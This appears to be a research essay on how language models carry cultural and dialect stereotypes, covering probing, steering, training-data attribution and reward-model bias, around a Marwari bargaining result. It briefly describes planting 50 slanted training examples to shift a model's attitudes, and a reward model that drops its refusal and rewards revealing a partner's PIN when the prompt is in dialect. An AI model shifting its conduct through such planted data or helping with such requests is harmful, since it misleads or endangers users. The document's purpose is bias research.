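A model can contain a lot of knowledge about a place without using it when someone writes in the local language. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", which is correct for Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, studied this with questions that offered an American answer and a local one, such as which of two names is more common "here". They tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

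Models usually gave more local answers to a question in English that named the country than to one in the local language that did not. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. The two questions differ in language as well as context, so the model's poor Bengali could explain part of the gap. But adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap.

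The word "Marwari" in an English instruction may affect the model in a similar way to an instruction written in Marwari. Patching in Gemma 2 9B suggests that a language and an explicit cue affect the model by the same route, because both began to make answers local at the same layer, though the effect of language alone was weaker.

Veselovsky and colleagues then built steering vectors by taking the average state for prompts that mentioned the country and subtracting the average for prompts that didn't. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer. Guessing between the two options would give 50%.

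| Questions | Country not stated | Not stated, with steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Culture, from an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Culture, written by a model | 56% | 61% | 79% |

Steering helped a lot with cities and names but little with broader questions about culture. A vector built from English prompts also worked in the other languages. The researchers also built a vector from the difference between prompts in a local language and the same prompts in English, with no country stated in either. It was less effective, which suggests that changing the language alone carries only part of the cultural signal.

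Stating the country made the models' stories more alike, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotypical. Steered stories were more varied and less stereotypical than those written with the country stated, but still fitted the culture. So a model can draw more on local knowledge without drawing equally on stereotypes. More information about Rajasthan in a Marwari-speaking agent's hidden states would not show that the agent had a trader stereotype.

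In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that many cultural features respond to food, places and institutions, such as olive oil in Mediterranean countries. These features concern facts about a place rather than beliefs about how its people behave.

### Impressions of the person writing

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for two traits, warmth and competence, instead of knowledge. These are the same dimensions on which models rated residents of Chinese provinces. When they asked three small models for an impression of the user, the answers matched the intended trait 48% to 57% of the time, about as often as guessing would, because the models nearly always chose the flattering option.

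The researchers therefore trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether a message came from a warm or cold, competent or incompetent user. They had each model write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "caring and unintelligent", then recorded its hidden states as it processed them. Four human raters' judgments of messages mostly matched the intended traits. The best probes were right 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. Probes worked best around the middle layers and usually beat a program that classified messages only by which words they contained.

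The warm messages contained more tentative words, such as "wondering" and "could", and the cold ones contained more negations. Casual forms such as "gonna" were associated with low competence. When Deas and McKeown gave Llama 3.1 8B matched texts in African American English and standard English, the probes scored the writers of the African American English texts as much less competent and slightly less warm.

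They also compared the probes' readings with replies to 2,000 real user messages. A larger model tended to rate replies higher when the warmth and competence readings were higher. Replies tended to contain more hedging (words that express uncertainty) when the competence reading was lower. According to their statistical model, for the same warmth reading and lengths of message and reply, the lowest possible competence reading corresponds to 2.0 to 3.3 times as many hedging words as the highest, depending on the language model.

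These results fit the idea that dialect evokes a trait that affects the reply, but they also have a simpler explanation. In the messages that models wrote for "unintelligent" users, "computers" became "computors" and "stuff" became "stuf". The competence probe may therefore respond partly to unusual spelling, which is also common in written African American English. An unclear message may get a hedged reply because it is hard to answer, whatever the model associates with the writer. Deas and McKeown did not test whether changing the internal signal changes the replies.

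### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe trained to distinguish Marwari from Hindi would probably be almost perfectly accurate, but the difference might not affect an offer. Researchers also fit the probe's weights to the data, so the probe may combine the hidden state's values in a way that no later layer does.

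A model can contain information that does not affect its output as expected. *CRANE* (2026) points out that neurons whose activity correlates with a language may not be needed for that language. Qian and Scherrer found features that clearly distinguished related output languages, yet changing the last token's state did not change which language the model wrote. They also found that the push towards English strongly affected the output but barely showed up in the features, so failing to find a representation does not prove that it is absent.

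In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave models matched conversations with or without hints about the user, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, and then asked for five films. In the clearest cases, the more the hints changed the models' hidden states, the more the films changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. As a stronger test, the researchers suppressed the direction associated with race in Qwen3-8B's hidden states. In conversations that hinted at race and age, this reduced the share of films associated with the hinted race by 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction made almost no difference.

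That figure overstates the effect of removing the signal once, because it comes from subtracting the signal five times over, which pushes the model's state well past neutral. A hint also has a topic, so a model that recommends a film about Kwanzaa after someone mentions the holiday may just be continuing the conversation, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. All their conversations were in English.

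### From a trait to an offer

Changing a trait inside a model can also change how it shares and invests money. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either generous or selfish and had it share 100 units with a stranger. It gave away 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. The researchers turned the difference inside the model between these two conditions into a steering vector, then applied it with neither word in the prompt. In a game where the model could invest with a partner, steering towards generosity raised the average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and steering towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. Offers in the ultimatum game moved in the same directions. The model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the vector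 was not just making every number larger.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result with Qwen 2.5 7B, whose average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. When steered towards forgiveness, the model sounded more forgiving but acted less forgivingly in some games. A bargaining experiment should therefore measure the offers an agent makes rather than how tough it sounds. Sun and Zhang also found partly separate representations for the model's own altruism and the altruism it expected from others. This distinction could help show whether a Marwari-speaking seller holds out because it is "shrewd" itself or because it expects a shrewd buyer.

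### The missing experiment

Deas and McKeown link a dialect to a trait reading, Yan and colleagues link a hint to an internal signal that affects recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues link a trait to an offer. The three studies use different models and tasks, and none changes the language an agent speaks. To test the Marwari explanation, a study would have to connect these links in one agent.

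The experimenter would first build a direction for "shrewd seller" from matched descriptions of shrewd and ordinary sellers. The descriptions should not mention Marwaris, or the direction might represent the name instead of the trait. The probe must also recognise shrewd sellers in Marwari text, because a direction built from Hindi may not work there. The experimenter then measures the trait just before the seller's first offer:

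s = h · u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and h · u multiplies the matching numbers in h and u and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that s averages 4 in Hindi and 6 in Marwari, and that average prices are 48 and 52. The intervention removes only the difference:

h′ = h − (6 − 4) × u

If removing the difference in s lowers the Marwari price from 52 to 49, about three of the four extra coins depend on this direction. Adding 2 × u in Hindi should then raise the Hindi price. If s is higher in Marwari but removing the difference doesn't change the price, the model associates the language with shrewdness but doesn't use that association in its offers. Running the games with and without the community label would show which of the two cues raises s.

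The experimenter also has to check that steering hasn't damaged the model. Sun and Zhang found that very strong steering made answers less coherent and sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese, which would ruin an experiment about language. Wu and colleagues used steering to weaken six models' preference for standard English over African American English by 10% to 23%, but the strongest settings made two of the models worse at handling standard English. Steering equally strongly in a random direction should therefore not change the price, and the agent should still understand the rules after the intended steering.

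All this requires access to the model's internal numbers. Outsiders have that access to open models like Llama and Qwen, but not to the four models in the original Marwari games. One of those four was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues traced, so Anthropic at least has had the tools to do this with that model.

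## Can the effect be traced to training data?

Steering can show that an agent uses an association between Marwari and shrewdness, but not where the model learned it. In the first version of their paper, Sinha and colleagues wrote that English text over-represents Western consumers looking for a good deal, that commercial text in Indian languages reflects bazaar haggling, and that the Marwari result came directly from stereotyped scripts in the training data. They inferred this from the games, without access to the data.

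The researchers explained the English games in a similar way. They had predicted that English-speaking agents would be assertive and that player 1 would benefit. The agents were agreeable in the ultimatum game, favoured the buyer (player 2) in the buy-sell game and traded cautiously in the resource exchange game. The researchers counted all three results as support for their prediction, attributing the first to Western fairness, the second to bargain hunting and the third to risk avoidance. The only way to find out which of these habits appear in the training text is to examine that text.

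### Four imbalances

Training data can be uneven in at least four ways, and each would affect a Marwari-speaking agent differently.

The most obvious explanation is the quantity of training data. If a model was trained on little text in either Marwari or Mewari, it should misread offers and write clumsily in both, whatever people think of either community.

The kind of text matters too. If most of the Marwari in a corpus is scripture, song lyrics, machine translation and one-line encyclopedia entries, the model may learn many Marwari words but few of the phrases people use to haggle. Its agents would then probably sound stiff or strange, and do worse at bargaining than at retelling a parable.

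Of the imbalances in training data, authorship is the most likely to produce a stereotype. Speakers of a language write some of the text, and other people write about them, often in the majority language. If most of a model's training text about Marwaris is Hindi and English journalism about business dynasties, which hardly mentions farmers near Jodhpur, the name "Marwari" should affect prices even when the agents speak Hindi.

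Post-training may also cover some languages much better than others. If developers used mainly English examples to teach a model to avoid stereotypes, a stereotype that no longer appears in English might still appear in Marwari. Comparing the model before and after post-training should then show a large drop in stereotyping in English and little change in Marwari.

Outsiders can't check any of this for the four models in the Marwari games, so the available evidence comes from other languages and from models with open data.

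### Does less text mean more stereotypes?

Le Jeune and colleagues used their stories in ten languages to test whether the amount of training text in a language matters. They estimated this amount by each language's share of the pages in a 2026 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They compared this share with two counts of harmful associations. The first was the number of different associations that appeared in a language. The second counted an association once for every model that produced it, so if five models linked Jewish characters with finance in French, that added 1 to the first count and 5 to the second.

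The number of different associations had almost no relationship with the amount of text (rank correlation 0.18, p = 0.63). Italian had 171, Dutch 170, Arabic 157 and English only 150, although English has by far the most text. The count that included every model rose somewhat with the amount of text (0.56, p = 0.10). If that trend is real, it is the opposite of what we would expect if having less text led to more associations.

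With only ten languages, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. If the British raters missed more stereotypes in Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian, the counts for languages with less text would be too low, and the correlation would look more positive than it is. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore warn against reading the upward trend as an effect of corpus size.

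These results count against the idea that a model stereotypes more in a language because it has read less of it. They don't address the other imbalances, because a language's share of web pages doesn't show whether its speakers or a translation program wrote them. They are also weak evidence about Marwari, because even the smallest of the ten languages has a lot of text.

More training text does not always improve a model's ability to interpret a word, either. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested how well models could identify the names of places, dishes and people in matching Arabic and English passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, the figures were 99.9% and 98.6%.

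Naous and Xu then counted how often each Arab name appeared in a large web corpus. The models did best with names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They often failed on very rare names, and in Arabic they also did much worse on names that appeared more than a million times.

Many of those very common names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, the name of a dish, also means "flipped" in Arabic. Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning, so the models handled them better. Models also did worse on names that were common in the text of other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

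The apparent preference for Western culture was therefore partly a problem with ambiguous spellings. Marwari shares its script with Hindi, so an agent could likewise misread an offer if a Marwari word is spelled like a Hindi word with another meaning. Naous and Xu left the question of where stereotypes come from to future work.

### Lyrics, adverts and imitations

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked directly at what kind of text corpora contain and who wrote it. They searched 12 open corpora for African American English, using a program trained on tweets. In most of them, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents were in the dialect. Dolma had about 3.1 million such documents out of 2.5 billion, or 0.12%. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

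Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics checked a sample from C4, another of the corpora. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program gave a 50% to 60% chance of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it gave a chance above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A program that counts Marwari pages would need the same kind of check, because it could easily count Hindi pages by mistake.

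About 12% of the dialect documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics. The speakers also thought that 51% of the texts with dialect features probably did not come from native speakers. Most of these looked machine-generated, but some came from companies imitating the dialect, such as an advert with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on such text partly learns outsiders' idea of the dialect.

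The speakers judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because their agreement on which texts did so was no better than chance. It was −0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on whether a native speaker had written a text was 0.62. The study therefore gives better evidence about authorship than about how common stereotypes are in the corpus.

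Developers worsen the imbalance when they clean the data. The C4 dataset excludes pages that contain any word on a list of banned terms. Based on the published counts, this filter removed 37% of the documents in African American English, compared with less than 8% of all documents. It removed many offensive texts, as intended, but also changed which features of the dialect were common in the remaining texts. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove texts in the dialect than texts in standard English.

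If poor speakers or translation programs wrote many of the articles in small-language Wikipedias, a model trained on them would learn unnatural grammar. This would explain mistakes in Low German or Marwari better than it would explain a stereotype of Marwari speakers as traders. A model also does not necessarily reproduce the caricatures in its training data. Deas and colleagues examined the corpora as a possible source of bias but did not test whether models trained on more lyrics and imitations judge speakers more harshly.

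### Stereotypes that cross languages

A model could learn a trader stereotype about Marwari speakers from text in other languages. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) looked for American, Russian, Chinese and Indian stereotypes in models' output in other languages. They first asked people from the four countries how their society sees 30 groups, including immigrants, housewives and Gujaratis, on 16 scales such as poor to wealthy. Only 151 of the 286 participants passed the quality checks.

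The researchers then measured how strongly three older models, mBERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5, associated the same groups with the same traits in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. For GPT-3.5, they had the model choose a theme for a story about a group, such as "wealthy" or "confident". For each model and language, they fitted an equation like this one for Hindi:

model's score in Hindi = a₁ × American view + a₂ × Russian view + a₃ × Chinese view + a₄ × Indian view + b × Hindi-only model's score + constant

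Each score is for one group and one trait. Suppose Indians and a model trained only on Hindi both rate immigrants and feminists as equally threatening, but Americans rate immigrants as more threatening than feminists. If a₁ is positive, the equation predicts that the multilingual model will also rate immigrants as more threatening in Hindi. Cao and colleagues call this *stereotype leakage*.

Of 36 possible leaks of stereotypes between languages, 12 were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Seven were in GPT-3.5, where English stereotypes affected all three other languages. Stereotypes also leaked into English. For example, GPT-3.5 linked several groups more strongly with religion in English, as Indians did in the survey.

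Hindi received the most leaks, four across the three models, and Cao and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has less text than the other languages. This is weak evidence about low-resource languages, because Hindi was the only one they tested and two of its four leaks barely reached significance (p = 0.047 and 0.048).

Stereotypes may also cross between languages before a model is trained. Hindi websites carry translated American news and films, and 39% of the Russian, Chinese and Indian participants used American social media. A model could therefore pick up an American stereotype from Hindi text. The Hindi-only model in the equation should account for this, but it was small and was trained on only some of the Hindi on the web. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a causal test would require retraining the models without one of the languages.

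Their results for Gujaratis are the closest to the Marwari case. Indians associated Gujaratis with traits such as wealthy, competitive and confident, and GPT-3.5 made similar associations in English and Russian. In the bargaining games, GPT-3.5 also sold at smaller losses in Gujarati than in English. These two findings may not be connected, because GPT-4o got lower prices as a seller in Gujarati than in English, and "competitive" is a much broader trait than "shrewd trader".

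### Counting words that occur together

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can look for the source of an association by counting how often two words appear near each other in it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for food and clothing in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, using OLMo-7B, which was trained on the open corpus Dolma. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and extracted the foods from its answers.

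For each food and culture, they then searched Dolma for documents that mentioned both. To exclude documents that merely listed many countries, they calculated

ratio = mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures

If the ratio was at least 1, the document counted as long as the food and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B could read at once. If the ratio was between 0.5 and 1, they had to be within two sentences of each other. For example, if a document mentions Japan three times, Korea twice and China twice, the ratio for Japan is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, so the document links miso soup with Japan only if the two appear within two sentences of each other.

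Finally, the researchers divided the number of such documents by the number of documents that mentioned the food. They concluded that the model had memorised the link between a food and a culture if the result for that culture was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which the model had named the food.

This rule can never count a food as memorised if the model named it for six or seven cultures. Among n numbers, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, and for six or seven numbers that limit is below the required 2.6. Li and colleagues used a different rule for five cultures or fewer, but not for six or seven, so their totals may be slightly too low.

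By this measure, the model had memorised 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct clothes for at least one culture. But memorised items made up only about 4% of its answers about food and less than 1% of those about clothing. Most answers were generic, such as "chicken" or "t-shirt". The model had memorised more foods for cultures mentioned in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67. So the quantity of data seems to affect how much a model memorises about a community, although it did not predict harmful stereotypes in the stories.

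The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures, for example by dressing Koreans in kimonos. This could complicate the comparison between Marwari and Mewari. If the model has learned little about Mewari speakers, it may give them the Marwaris' reputation for trade. Prices would then rise for both names, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that no stereotype was involved.

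Counting stereotypes also requires a different calculation from counting foods. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents about Gujaratis, of which 1,000 contain "shrewd", and 5,000 documents about Marwaris, of which 250 contain it. The method for foods would link "shrewd" more strongly with Gujaratis, because more of the documents containing the word are about them. But a document about Marwaris is five times as likely to contain it (5% compared with 1%), which is closer to what people mean by a stereotype. Somebody would also have to read a sample of the documents, because a word count would not distinguish "Marwaris are not especially shrewd" from "Marwaris are especially shrewd".

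### Searching for the source of an offer

A researcher can also start from what an agent wrote, using a program that splits the agent's messages into short runs of words and looks each one up in an index of the corpus. If a Marwari-speaking seller uses a sales pitch that appears word for word in an old story about a Marwari merchant, the story is a likely source of the wording. Deas and colleagues used a similar method to compare dialect documents with song lyrics.

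Searching the training data for matching text finds copied words but not copied ideas. Even a small change in spelling, such as "goin" for "going", hides a match. If a model playing a seller learned to hold out for a high price from an English history of Indian business, then wrote its offer in Marwari, the search would find no match. Common phrases produce irrelevant matches, since "that is my final price" must appear in thousands of documents that had no particular effect on the model.

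*Influence functions* avoid the need for matching words. They estimate how much more or less probable an output would be if the model had given one training document slightly more weight:

influence ≈ g_output · (H⁻¹ g_document)

Here g_document lists how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make the document more probable, and g_output does the same for the output. H⁻¹ adjusts for some of these numbers affecting the model's predictions much more than others. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers and needs no adjustment. If g_document is (2, 1) and g_output is (3, −1), the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. This is positive, so training on the document made the output more probable. Real models have billions of internal numbers, so researchers have to approximate H⁻¹.

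For the haggling game, the output should be a comparison, such as how much more probable an opening price of 56 is than one of 50. Otherwise the most influential documents might be ones from which the model learned to write numbers or Marwari. The experimenter should repeat this for the Hindi games and look for documents that raise the price only in Marwari.

These are still estimates, and different methods can identify different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. Anyone looking for the origin of the Marwari result should therefore choose the methods in advance and report all of them.

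### Changing the data and training again

Retraining a model on altered data is the most convincing test, but it takes a lot of computing time even on a small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checked its influence estimates by retraining, which took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) reports one of the few experiments that trained comparable models on different languages. The researchers trained six models from scratch, each with about 2.7 billion parameters, and tested them for bias in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. With the same total amount of training text, multilingual models were less biased than single-language models in all five languages and on both bias tests.

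This result and stereotype leakage can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Adding other languages may bring in foreign stereotypes while leaving room for fewer local ones. The models were also weak. The English, German, French and Spanish ones scored only 32% to 35% on a four-option reading test, where guessing gives 25%. A model that barely understands a question can't reliably apply a stereotype to it, so differences in comprehension may explain some of the differences in bias. The bias tests were also machine-translated from tests designed largely around American stereotypes.

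Experiments that change the training data take less compute after pretraining than during it. *f-INE* (2025) added 50 slanted examples about each of several public figures and other entities to a clean set of instructions and answers. In one example, the instruction was to name two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives, and the answer listed them with the comment that critics saw them as "more about optics than effective change". Models trained on the mixture became more negative about the entities. The researchers could then check whether influence estimates identified the planted examples.

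A similar experiment could test whether a community's reputation in training text can change how an agent bargains. The experimenter would invent a community, train one copy of a model on passages that portray its members as shrewd traders, and train another on equally long passages that portray them as keen gardeners. If only the first copy asked for higher prices when told to speak the community's language, text alone would be enough to produce the effect, though this would not show that text produced it in GPT-4o with Marwari.

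The f-INE result also suggests that the effect could come from post-training as well as pretraining. If 50 examples per name can change how a model writes about a person, a small number of post-training examples about a community might change how it writes about that community.

### Which languages does post-training cover?

Post-training often relies on a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers adjust the main model to produce answers with higher scores, so a bias in the reward model can spread to the main model's answers.

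Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. All 17 models then picked the better answer less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

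The researchers also tested whether reward models give higher scores to standard English. All 17 did on the rewritten texts. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference.

The difference suggests that the reward models were partly reacting to awkward writing. In an earlier check, speakers of the dialect rated texts from part of the rewriting program only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Awkward writing may also explain the fall in accuracy, since that result comes entirely from rewritten texts. The human-written pairs are an imperfect comparison too, because they had no prompt, and reward models normally score responses to one.

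These results show how post-training can make a model work less well for one variety of a language than for another, but they don't show post-training creating a stereotype. A reward model that scores standard English higher trains the main model to write standard English, not to associate speakers of other varieties with being lazy or shrewd.

Post-training may instead leave stereotypes from pretraining in place. GPT-3.5's descriptions of Black people improved while its associations with their dialect barely changed, which fits this explanation. So does the finding that models refused borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi or Arabic. But companies seldom publish their post-training data, and Mire and colleagues note that little is known about who supplies the human choices. Probably almost none of this data is in Marwari, but this is a guess for the models in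 the bargaining games.

With an open model, an experimenter could test the prediction directly by measuring how strongly the model associates Marwaris with shrewdness before and after post-training, using prompts in English, Hindi and Marwari. If the association weakens in English but not in Marwari, uneven coverage is a likely reason. If it is equally strong in all three languages, coverage explains little. The model must also be competent in Marwari, or a weak association could just reflect a failure to process the question.

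### Evidence that would have supported the trader explanation

Sinha and colleagues could have tested part of their explanation without access to private training data by adding an open model such as OLMo to the games and checking whether its sellers also got higher prices in Marwari. If they did, a search of Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, could have shown whether words for shrewdness appear more often near "Marwari" than near "Gujarati", "Punjabi" and "Mewari".

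The language and authorship of those passages would matter as much as their number. If outsiders wrote most of them in English or Hindi, that would fit the explanation based on authorship, and the name "Marwari" alone should raise the price. If the haggling instead comes from dialogue in Marwari stories and plays, an agent could bargain hard by imitating it, without drawing on a stereotype about Marwaris. Removing the name from the prompt should then make little difference, as long as the agents still speak Marwari.

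Training matched models would be the decisive test. The first would be trained on the original corpus, and the second on a copy in which the passages about shrewd Marwaris describe shrewd traders from no particular community. This edit keeps the information about trading and removes only its link to the name. The third would be trained on a copy with the same number of changes to other passages about Marwaris, such as those about food or festivals, in case losing any information about the community affects the price. Each version would need several training runs because models trained on the same data can still differ by chance. If the trader explanation is correct, the higher Marwari price should disappear in the second version and remain in the other two.
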